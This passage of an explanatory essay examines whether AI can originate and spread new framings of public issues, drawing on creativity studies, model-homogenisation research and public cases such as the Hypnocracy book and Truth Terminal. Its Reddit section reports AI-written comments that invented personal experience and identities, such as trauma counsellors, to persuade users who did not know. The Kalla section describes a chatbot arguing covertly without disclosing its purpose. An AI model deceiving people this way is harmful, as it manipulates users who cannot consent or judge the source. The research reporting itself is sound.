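Dütting and colleagues then used language models to search for good frames. In one test, an estate agent called Jeremy wants to attract particular buyers. A model wrote a description of him, estimated what a given buyer would believe about his houses after reading it, and checked the description for accuracy. Software calculated the best rule for recommending houses and the agent's resulting payoff. The model used this feedback to revise the description, then repeated the process.

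For Henry, a single man who loves the outdoors, the payoff to the agent, Jeremy, rose from 0.30 with Jeremy's original profile to 0.40, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.41. The description for Henry mentioned Jeremy's hiking and said that his past work as a contractor helped him find homes that needed little maintenance. The description for Lilly, a mother of three with a dog, said that the same work helped him find spacious family homes. Stressing different benefits of the same experience is a small example of emphasis framing. The description for Lilly also credited Jeremy with eight years of experience helping families buy suburban homes, a specialty that his profile doesn't mention.

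Those payoffs depend on the model's guesses about buyers. The researchers asked 50 Americans what Henry or Lilly would believe after reading the descriptions. The participants' answers moved in the same direction as the model's estimates, but by less. A campaign that relied on simulated readers would probably overestimate how well its frames worked, though it could use the simulations to discard bad ideas before paying for a survey.

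### Beliefs and priorities

In this mathematical model, a frame changes what the receiver thinks is likely, as some real frames do. Dütting and colleagues cite experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People played differently when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game", apparently because the name changed what they expected the other player to do.

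In the rally experiment, the frames instead changed how much importance people gave to public order. In the courtroom, a similar change would affect the judge's threshold for conviction but not his belief about guilt. Suppose a speech about victims persuades him that freeing a guilty person is worse than he had thought, so he becomes willing to convict when the probability of guilt is 0.375. For any threshold h above his starting belief p, the prosecutor's best rule leads to conviction with probability p/h. Since p is still 0.3, the probability of conviction is 0.3/0.375 = 0.8.

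The conviction rate rises by slightly more than it did with the crime wave, but this judge isn't mistaken about how many defendants are guilty. Crime figures could correct a judge misled about a crime wave, but an opponent would have to argue about how bad it is to convict the innocent to change this judge's mind back.

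## Can AI originate new framings?

The experiments on reframing used familiar frames, such as liberal and conservative ones. We remember influential thinkers for frames that people weren't yet using, or weren't yet applying to a particular issue.

Nobody seems to have checked systematically whether a model's framing of a public issue is new to that issue. The available evidence is less direct, covering how good models' best ideas are, how similar those ideas are to one another, and how well anyone can predict which will succeed.

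### The best of many attempts

Most people who try to change how the public sees an issue fail, so the average attempt is weak evidence about the few that succeed. A source of ideas that is usually mediocre but occasionally brilliant can matter more than one that is reliably good.

Suppose we could score every framing by how much influence it deserves, and the scores of human attempts followed a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds fell between -1 and 1. If 10,000 people each made one independent attempt, we would expect the best to score about 3.85.

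Now suppose an AI makes a million independent attempts, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its average attempt beats 84% of the human ones. The best of a million draws from a bell curve is about 4.86 standard deviations above the average, so the AI's best attempt scores about 1 + 0.5 × 4.86 = 3.43. This is lower than the best human score, even though the AI is better on average and makes a hundred times as many attempts. If its standard deviation were 0.7, its best attempt would score about 4.40, well above the best human one.

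Those attempts were assumed to be independent, but texts from one model tend to share the same strengths and blind spots. If the AI's scores correlate at 0.5, half of their variance comes from a component that all million attempts share, and more attempts can't improve that component. The best score in the first AI case then falls to about 2.72.

Someone also has to pick out the best attempt. Let r be the correlation between the chooser's predictions and the real scores within one source's attempts, where 1 is perfect foresight and 0 is guessing. The expected score of the attempt that the chooser picks is:

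m + r × s × √(1 − c) × k

Here m is the source's average, s is its standard deviation, c is the correlation between attempts, and k is 3.85 for 10,000 attempts or 4.86 for a million.

| Source | Best attempt (r = 1) | Attempt picked by a poor chooser (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 3.85 | 1.16 |
| AI, deviation 0.5 | 3.43 | 1.73 |
| AI, deviation 0.7 | 4.40 | 2.02 |
| AI, deviation 0.5, correlated attempts | 2.72 | 1.52 |

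A poor chooser ends up with something closer to the source's average, which favours the AI. In the first AI case, the AI's pick beats the human one whenever r is below about 0.70. But the AI's pick is no longer exceptional, since about 400 of the 10,000 human attempts would score at least 1.73.

The bell curve is also an assumption. If a few framings are far better than a bell curve would predict, the extremes matter even more compared with the average.

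### Average and best in tests of creativity

In the Divergent Association Task, a common test of creativity, test-takers list ten words that are as different from one another as possible. According to Silicon Canals, software represents each word by the contexts in which it usually appears, measures the distance between every pair of the first seven valid words, and multiplies the average by 100.

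*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2024) compared models with 100,000 people on this test. According to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, models such as GPT-4 scored higher than the average person but well below highly creative people. The more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth scored higher still.

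HKU Bulletin (2026) reports another comparison, in which about 10,000 people and 200,000 AI responses both averaged about 79. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, apparently an account of the same project, found that humans did better among the highest scores. In both this comparison and the first AI case above, the AI's average was similar to or better than the humans', but the humans' best was better than the AI's.

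Naming unrelated words is very different from framing an issue, though, and tests that require whole ideas can have the opposite result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, gave six problems to human teams and to groups of AI models that discussed their ideas. The problems included plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". GPT-4.1 rewrote all the ideas in the same plain style, and five people scored them for novelty and usefulness without knowing their source. The creativity score was the product of these two scores and ranged from 0 to 1.

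| | Human teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 341 | 4,541 |
| Average score | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Score that 5% of ideas exceeded | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Best idea | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The AI's best idea had an unfair advantage because it was chosen from 13 times as many ideas as the best human one. The third row, which doesn't depend on the number of ideas, shows that about one AI idea in 20 scored roughly as high as the best human idea or higher. The study's margins of error also imply that the two groups' scores were about equally spread out. So in this experiment, the AI's higher average didn't come with a narrower spread, which would have kept its ideas out of the top places.

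The volunteers on the human teams, more than half of them students, had up to 12 minutes per problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from those of the word tests because they used newer models and a different kind of task. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) also attributes contradictory findings in this field to differences in method. Influential thinkers are far rarer than one person in ten, so even the top tenth of participants in the word test are a poor stand-in for them.

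### Memes by people, AI and both

Internet memes are a little closer to framing, because a caption gives a familiar picture a new meaning and people pass on the ones they like. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025), people wrote captions about work, food and sport for popular meme pictures. Some worked alone, others could ask GPT-4o for help, and GPT-4o also wrote captions by itself. A separate group of 98 people then rated 150 memes from each source for how funny, creative and shareable they were.

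On average, memes made by AI alone scored highest for humor, creativity and shareability, although their lead in shareability over memes people made with AI help was too small to be reliable. Most of the difference came from memes about work. People working alone, however, made most of the four funniest memes. The four most creative were split evenly between people working alone and people with AI help, who also made two of the four most shareable.

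Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the kinds of humour most people like, while individuals drew on experiences that occasionally produced something better. That would give AI a higher average and a narrower spread. But four memes per scale is very little evidence, and each meme probably had only about a dozen ratings, so a few generous raters could have put one in the top four. The human captions also came from their writers' own lists of favourites.

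People with AI help came up with more meme ideas than people working alone, but raters liked the two groups' memes about equally. The extra ideas may have been no better than the rest, or some may have been better and the participants failed to recognise them.

### How much AI answers resemble one another

Homogenisation, the loss of variety when many people use the same models, would make a million attempts less useful. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) trace it partly to how models learn. Training a model to predict the next word favours likely continuations over unusual ones, and tuning it on human ratings can reduce variety further. People who rely on models may then pick up the same habits and produce text that later models learn from.

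*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

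In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They labelled the metaphor for time in 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected. The river appeared in 80.5% of the newer answers and 90.2% of the older ones. The weaver was one of many rare metaphors, along with pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, and an outstanding framing could be among them.

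They also argue that a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and roughly a length. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% were still more than 0.8 similar, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of pairs above that level in a test designed to encourage variety. That is higher, but the excess is much smaller than a comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggests.

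Neither team knows how varied human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might use the comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the answers people submitted had come from AI. They didn't use the pilot as a baseline.

The evidence that models' answers are becoming more similar is clearer than the evidence on how similar they are. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing only models from different companies. On a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer, the average distance between models' answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the requests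 that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers compared each list of uses as a single text, so some of the larger drop could come from newer models laying out their lists in similar ways.

Similarly worded answers can differ in quality, so none of these figures can be used directly as the correlation in the worked example. But if a million texts contained only 50 distinct framings, the AI would in effect have made 50 attempts. In the first AI case, the expected score of the best of 50 is about 2.12, compared with 3.43 for the best of a million.

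Asking for originality helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that on a word test that also required answers to be appropriate, advanced models tended to give more appropriate but less novel answers than smaller ones. They suspect that training and tuning cause this shift.

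Later models may also learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) simulated this over ten generations with two small models. Rare forms of language disappeared first. The systematic link between sentence structure and meaning eventually weakened too, unless the researchers kept only the passages that scored best on tests of comprehension and coherence. Keeping a random 70% of passages did not prevent this weakening.

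### Predicting which message will work

Models can already choose well among messages when they have plenty of feedback on similar ones. In the *Science* study of political persuasion, a model trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations made chatbots more persuasive by choosing their replies. Each of those conversations provided a measure of opinion change within minutes. A cultural framing can take decades to succeed, and there are only a few dozen famous successes to learn from.

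Jiang and colleagues tested how well language models judge open-ended answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the models' scores. Some of the models were ones that developers use to predict human ratings during tuning. The scores matched the ratings clearly less well when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them.

Both findings are discouraging for anyone who wants to pick the best framing from many competent ones, especially since influential thinkers often divide their readers. But any judge would do worse when the answers are similar. Similarly, height helps to predict who is good at basketball in the general population, but much less among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. The study also didn't measure how well a single human editor would have predicted the same averages, so it can't show that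 models are worse than people at choosing.

A model may also judge by different standards than its audience. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) compared the standards of six models with those of people and found the largest difference in how they treat context. This could make models worse at judging frames, because the same frame can suit one audience and offend another. The Czech women who rejected feminist framings in the 1990s were responding to their own history, which a judge who looked only at the text would miss.

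Researchers have had more success predicting which scientific papers will have an impact. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) review studies that did this by mapping the ideas in a field's publications and measuring where new papers fell on the map. They also warn that such forecasts are getting less reliable. The models used to describe a culture now produce part of it too, so their output changes what they are used to predict.

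A campaign could avoid some of this by testing its framings on people. But testing a million texts on 500 readers each would take 500 million readings, so a model or an editor would still have to discard nearly all the texts first. Luck also helps decide which of several good works succeeds, as the Music Lab experiment showed, and no model, editor or test audience can predict it.

### Do models only recombine?

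A common objection is that models cannot originate anything, because they only recombine what people have already written. If so, a model could apply the language of rights to a new issue, but could not have invented the idea of rights.

Recombining existing ideas distinguishes models from people only if people do something else. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring what an existing set of rules allows, and changing the rules themselves. Much of the human work we call original belongs to the first kind. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which influential scientific papers tended to combine ideas from more distant fields. It also quotes Einstein's remark that "combinatory play" seemed essential to productive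 thought.

The current version of one study tested 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on finding connections between unrelated things and using them to invent something. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that barnacles live on a whale's skin much as dust mites live in a mattress cover. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so the model proposed a drone that removes barnacles from whales.

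The 75 people who tried the same tasks scored below nearly every model. People and models both had the most trouble with blending, which means merging two things into a third with its own properties. Models often failed to find an abstract idea that the two things shared. Blending may be the task closest to original framing, since a thinker who presents wages as a form of theft has to find something wages and theft have in common.

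The models' inventions also overlapped. About one in five reused at least two properties that another model had invented for the same item, and such reuse was 14 times as likely with blends as with analogies. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to repeat each other as models from different companies. People and models tended to search different areas of meaning, so a person working with a model might find combinations that neither would find alone.

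Human ideas arise in clusters too. Guilbeault and colleagues review work showing that researchers can predict which scientific papers will closely resemble others written independently at almost the same time. The scientists who write such papers draw on overlapping sets of ideas. In experiments, large groups that had no contact with each other invented surprisingly similar categories for unfamiliar things. Rodbertus and Marx, who had similar theories of exploitation, may be an example from political thought.

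This weakens the objection, because it suggests that human originality also depends heavily on what a culture has already made available. But it doesn't remove the objection, because people also learn from experiences that nobody has written down. Suppose night-shift nurses share a kind of exhaustion that has no name. One of them could name it, say whose fault it is and turn a private complaint into a public issue. A model would have little to recombine until somebody described the experience, although the nurses might well describe it to a chatbot first.

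### Why new mathematics says little about framing

Models also produced new mathematics in 2026. This rules out the extreme objection that a model can only repeat what people have already written, and shows that a recombination can be both new and valuable. It is much weaker evidence that a model could originate an influential framing.

The main reason is that a mathematician, or sometimes a computer program, can check a proof step by step. In the worked example, such a checker is a chooser with r close to 1. If only one attempt in 100,000 is a correct proof, a million attempts will include about ten, and the checker will find them. Developers can also use checked proofs to train the next model. A million framings might also include ten excellent ones, but there is nothing comparable to a proof checker to find them.

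Mathematicians also often state a problem before anyone solves it, and they agree on what would count as a solution. A new framing can change what people think the problem is. For example, someone might argue that the minimum wage distracts from the question of who owns the companies. This doesn't solve the original problem, and supporters of a higher minimum wage may not accept that ownership is a better problem to work on.

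A study by Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, cited by Guilbeault and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. They used a language model trained on text from an earlier period to simulate political partisans, and could forecast the arguments and attitudes of real partisans in later crises. The model therefore generated some arguments before they appeared in public debate. But it was predicting how people with known loyalties would respond to a new event, which is closer to extending an old frame than to creating one. A more demanding test would give such a model the public issues of its own period, with no party to imitate, and check whether it produced framings that were absent from its training text and that people later adopted.

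## Have ideas made with AI spread in public?

Experiments rarely run long enough to show whether a framing spreads, but a few public cases come closer. For each case, it helps to ask who chose, wrote and promoted the idea, how far it spread, and what would probably have happened without AI. The most fully documented case is "hypnocracy", a word that an Italian philosopher developed in conversation with two chatbots.

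### A book by an invented philosopher

In the winter of 2024–25, Andrea Colamedici's publishing house Tlon, which he co-founded, released *Ipnocrazia* (*Hypnocracy*), an essay on Donald Trump, Elon Musk and digital power. Tlon credited the essay to Jianwei Xun, a fictitious philosopher from Hong Kong living in Berlin, and listed Colamedici as the translator.

*Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* (Capra, 2026) quotes the book's thesis that those in power no longer need to suppress the truth, and instead keep the public in a kind of trance by multiplying competing stories until nobody can find a fixed point of reference. This thesis has most of what Entman looks for in a frame. It identifies a problem, names two culprits and offers a remedy of sorts, which is to stay critically alert while moving between rival versions of reality.

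Colamedici chose the subject. He told El Cronista, in *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA*, that he wanted a name for a new form of political domination because people now say "fascism" so often that the word lets them stop thinking. He thought chatbots usually harm thought by agreeing with the user, so he told ChatGPT and Claude to break his concepts and go beyond them. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, he also set one AI against another. The word "hypnocracy" came out of these exchanges, and he says he can't tell whether it is his or the machine's.

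Accounts of who wrote the text differ. eWeek, drawing on an interview Colamedici gave to WIRED, reports that the chatbots produced ideas and he wrote the drafts. MOW's *Truffa o genialata* defends him on the ground that he wrote the book and AI only helped. But Victor Mair, in Language Log's *Jianwei Xun*, credits the two AI platforms as the authors and calls Colamedici the "idea man". Colamedici says that a human and AIs wrote it together, and that anyone who asks a chatbot for a whole book will get nonsense. Determining how much each contributed would require the drafts and chat logs. In every account, though, a trained philosopher decided what to ask and which answers to keep, as the chooser does in the earlier worked example.

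### How it found readers

The book did well with the people who pass ideas on to the public, whom Hayek called "secondhand dealers in ideas". Gianluca Misuraca introduced the concept of hypnocracy at a discussion on AI and democracy in Cannes in February 2025, which the Spanish newspaper El País covered. Two weeks later, Cimatti (2025), in *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*, welcomed Xun as someone who at last neither complained about AI nor feared it. Le Figaro interviewed Xun, and the French journal Le Grand Continent printed one of his essays. El Cronista reported that the book was reprinted three times in a month.

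Capra calls the essay an immediate bestseller, but WIRED, as quoted in BRT's *Orwell, Borges & AI* (2025), reported sales of about 5,000 copies across three languages by late April. That is respectable for a philosophical essay, but far smaller than the audience of the newspapers that discussed it.

The invented author probably helped the book's reception. Limón (2025), in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, found a profile on an academic website that gave Xun a background at Dublin University and years of advising global institutions on "strategic narratives". The profile doesn't support Colamedici's claim to El Cronista that he gave Xun no history and that Xun was only a name, an empty container into which readers projected something. Some readers may have trusted the book because of that career, which a chatbot could not honestly have claimed.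 The reception is therefore poor evidence of how the same text would have been received if it had been labelled as made with AI.

### The exposure

On 4 April 2025 Sabina Minardi, an editor at the Italian magazine L'Espresso, revealed that Xun was an invention. According to Limón, she found out after trying repeatedly to interview him. Colamedici says he had planned the revelation and Minardi had been in on it since December. Le Grand Continent's *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025) recalls that the journal published an interview the same day in which "Xun" explained what he was. The timing fits Colamedici's account but doesn't prove it, since he might also have rushed out the interview after learning that L'Espresso was about to expose him.

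El País withdrew its article about the Cannes debate. Limón also argued in the same newspaper that the missing AI label broke European law. That claim looks premature at best, because the labelling duties in the EU's AI Act did not yet apply. They also exempt text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

Other critics disagreed about what was wrong with the scheme. Mair called it "preposterous and diabolical" and asked who would answer for its consequences. Several of his readers thought Xun was simply a pseudonym, and one thought the episode showed only how easily empty prose passes for philosophy. L'Espresso's own director, Emilio Carelli, asked whether authorship mattered if the theses were correct or had at least started a serious debate.

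The criticism most relevant to the book's originality comes from *Authored Intelligence* (Cooley, 2025). Cooley argues that readers already knew the claim that a world known through media has no verifiable points of reference from Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) and its many precursors. The newer book gave the idea a name and applied it to Trump and Musk. Cooley also observes that learning an author was partly AI disturbed the public more than the book's warning that nobody can check what the media report.

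### What became of the word

The exposure brought the book new readers. Lacroix (2025) explains in *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts* that Philosophie magazine bought the French rights because its editors were so astonished by how the book came about and was received. In June 2025 Le Grand Continent held an evening of debate with "Xun", the writer Roberto Saviano and a panel of seven. Tlon's *Hypnocracy* page now lists an English translation alongside the French and Spanish ones.

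More work also appeared under Xun's name. *Hypnocracy* (2025), an essay in Purple magazine, carried a note disclosing how Xun was created. In January 2026 the Canadian magazine The Walrus ran *Trump Is the Greatest Hypnotist of Our Time*, which opens with researchers in Berlin circulating a philosophical book by a Japanese academic they invented. This story is so similar to Xun's own that it needs independent confirmation before anyone repeats it as fact. By then, Colamedici had written a second Xun book, about thinking in prompts.

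The word is still in print, but most of these uses come from Colamedici, from Xun, or from people discussing the affair. Misuraca's talk in Cannes is better evidence, because he used the concept to make a point about democracy and had no reason to be interested in its author, though he was still citing a recent book. If the term had spread, people who had never heard of Xun would be using it in arguments about, say, a local election, and no count shows this.

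Colamedici says he could have written a similar book alone, though not the same one. That seems about right, since he already had the subject, the training and the publishing house. Without AI, he would probably have published an essay on Trump and Musk under his own name, perhaps with a duller title, and without the scandal that spread the book around Europe.

### A joke religion with a billion-dollar coin

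Models supplied more of the content in the Truth Terminal case. In early 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other and published the transcripts, which included a mock religion based on a notorious obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion with Claude as co-author, then tuned a version of Meta's Llama model on material that included his own conversations with chatbots. That summer the tuned model got an account on X under the name Truth Terminal and posted messages promoting the religion. Ayrey kept control of the account.

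The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October 2024 an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency named after the religion, and the account endorsed it. Within weeks the coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper, but the price later fell by over 90%.

The coin's public prices show that something spread. But a trader can buy a coin because others are buying it, without reading the doctrine, and nothing suggests that buyers began using the doctrine to judge other questions. Joke coins with no AI involvement have also reached higher values. This one sold because an AI was promoting it, and that novelty wears off, so a second or third AI prophet would attract much less attention.

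### Agents preaching to agents

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for an owner. People may read the forum but are not meant to post. Within days, agents there had a religion called Crustafarianism, with a website, scriptures and a list of prophets. One owner said his agent had founded it while he slept.

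That account is anecdotal and hard to check. Owners can tell their agents what to write, and the security company Wiz found that humans could post while posing as agents. Wiz also found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

David Holtz studied the first three and a half days of activity and found little that resembled a movement. More than nine in ten comments received no reply, and about a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates. An agent that adds a verse to a scripture is continuing a text it was given, as language models generally do, so a long list of prophets doesn't imply that any agent was persuaded.

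One tenet of the creed, that memory is sacred, fits the agents' own situation well, since they lose track of earlier work unless they save it to a file. It has no obvious use for anyone else. Journalists and amused onlookers spread the story, and the public took it as a curiosity about AI. There is no good evidence that people adopted the creed.

### The spiral

Starting in the spring of 2025, some people who had very long conversations with chatbots posted that their chatbot had awakened, or had revealed a truth about recursion, resonance and "the spiral". Adele Lopez, who collected such posts in an essay that September, linked most of them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some users posted "seeds", passages that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar character.

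Here the model seems to have had the most influence over the choice of idea. Users who apparently had no contact with one another reported the same images, and the simplest explanation is that they were talking to the same model. Anthropic saw something related in its own tests, where two copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk freely tended to drift towards talk of cosmic unity and gratitude, and sometimes exchanged long strings of spiral emoji.

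An AI model can give thousands of users a similar idea in private on the same evening, so an idea can reach many people without passing from one to the next. Marx's ideas needed translators and a party to spread. If a political framing spread through a model in this way, it would look like a spontaneous change in public opinion.

No one knows how many people came to hold spiral beliefs. Lopez worked from public posts, which over-represent people eager to tell others, and some people may have posted the chatbot's words without much believing them. Users also contributed to these beliefs, since many had started by asking about consciousness or spiritual matters, and awakening and hidden unity are old themes in New Age writing. Without chatbots, some of these people would probably have found a similar belief elsewhere, though not in the same words or at the same time.

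### A covert experiment on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe the procedure:

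1. The replies came in three kinds. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote generic and personalised ones. A GPT-4o tuned on comments that had won deltas wrote the third kind.
2. For the personalised replies, another model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.
3. The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model acting as judge ranked them in a tournament.
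4. The winning reply went up after a random delay.

According to the team's draft paper, personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the tuned model 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. As in the *Science* study, personalising the replies added very little.

Those figures were never peer reviewed, and the comparison favours the models. An ordinary commenter may write two quick lines, whereas every AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The users also believed the AI replies came from people, and some were written as if by trauma counsellors or survivors of violence. Nobody can be sure that all the users the AI replied to were human.

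The experiment had already finished when the outcry began, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's own timeline, although their abstract describes it as halted after the outcry. The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users and moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum prohibits undisclosed bots, and that the accounts had profiled people and invented identities. The outcry did stop publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The study's leader received a formal warning.

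Reddit then let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed had a Llama model label all 1,532 of them.

| What the AI comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or research | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Claimed direct personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to an identity of the reader | 46.1% |
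| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |

A language model has no personal experience of being a teacher or a patient, so if the labels are right, nearly two thirds of the comments relied partly on invented experience. In other studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments did not claim any authority. Those studies covered different threads, so differences in topic may explain some of the contrast.

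Some labels also look imprecise. One published example counts as referring to the reader's identity because it mentions teenagers, who were the topic of the discussion. The abstract lists confirmation bias first among the mental shortcuts that the comments exploited, although it came fifth of eight, at 24.4%.

The experiment took place in people's ordinary activity, so it is valuable evidence on persuasion, but it does not show whether a framing can spread. The 1,532 comments appeared in 1,515 separate threads, on subjects from Costco's chicken to the voting age, and each argued against the view of the person who started the thread. Readers therefore had no common idea to pass on. The researchers also did not check whether people who awarded a delta still held the new view a month later.

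### Words that models favour

People pick up words from models. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development identified words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift". They searched hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes and found that speakers began using these words noticeably more often after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

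Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a model had polished. Researchers at Florida State University reduced that problem by using about 22 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their near-synonyms showed no consistent change. A few of the AI-associated words were already becoming more common before then, so chatbots may not explain all of the rise.

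This is the closest evidence here to unprompted spread, because the speakers were talking about their own subjects and probably didn't know their vocabulary had changed. But it shows a spread of style, since saying "delve" instead of "look into" doesn't express a position on anything. To find influence like that of "affirmative action", researchers would have to track terms that divide opinion, such as "undocumented" and "illegal" for the same migrants, and see whether speech moves towards the term that models use more often.

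### AI text in opinion pieces

Newspaper opinion pages are a more direct route for framings, since opinion writers aim to shape how readers see an issue. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran an AI detector on about 45,000 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. It flagged AI-generated text in these pieces 6.4 times as often as in news articles from the same papers, and many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. Disclosure seems rare, since only five of the 100 flagged articles the researchers read from a wider range of American newspapers mentioned AI.

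AI-text detectors make some mistakes, and they pick up wording rather than ideas. Two columns could look equally machine-written even if a model supplied the framing for only one of them. A senator who dictates her argument and has a model tidy the sentences has kept her own framing. If she only asks for 800 words on housing, the framing may come from the model, including whether the column blames planning law, interest rates or greedy landlords.

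In the second case, the model's default framing would reach readers with a senator's standing behind it, and her name would hide its origin. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default account of a historical event can move opinion slightly, so this is a plausible way for a model's framings to enter public debate. Showing that this happens would require comparing the frames themselves, for instance in flagged and unflagged columns by the same writers on the same issues. If the same few diagnoses kept appearing in the flagged columns, whatever the writers' politics, that would suggest that ideas were spreading as well as style.

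## What weakens AI persuasion outside experiments?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people agree to spend several minutes discussing a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds. Few people would choose to do that outside an experiment. People ask chatbots about everyday matters such as recipes, spreadsheets and sore knees, so a model could argue a political case only when the conversation turned to politics.

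### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a model can do under those conditions. The 3,160 participants used a chatbot in one of three arrangements, which Kalla assigned at random:

1. For eight weeks, a custom-built chatbot argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It did this by stealth, without revealing its purpose.
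2. An unmodified chatbot answered as usual.
3. An unmodified chatbot answered as usual, and the person then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, those shifts would be about 1 and 9 points. Kalla estimates that the equivalent changes on a policy question with two possible answers would be 1 and 21 percentage points.

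The true effect of the stealth may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. Even at the top of that range, the effect would be about 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

The average effect of 0.034 equals the share of people who encountered the hidden arguments multiplied by the average effect on those people. It could therefore be small because the arguments were weak or because few people encountered them. If only one person in ten discussed the policy with the chatbot, the average effect on them was 0.34, about as large as that of an open conversation. Most people probably have little reason to ask a chatbot about any particular economic policy, so low exposure may explain much of the result.

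This distinction matters little for an election, since few votes change either way. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for one economic policy over eight weeks, but it is less certain for subjects that people raise with chatbots every day, such as their health or their children's schooling.

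The comparison may also overstate the open conversation's advantage, because that conversation came at the end and its effect probably had little time to fade. In their *Science* study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is still four times the stealth effect.

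### Attention is scarcer than persuasiveness

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He thinks it is difficult to get people's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

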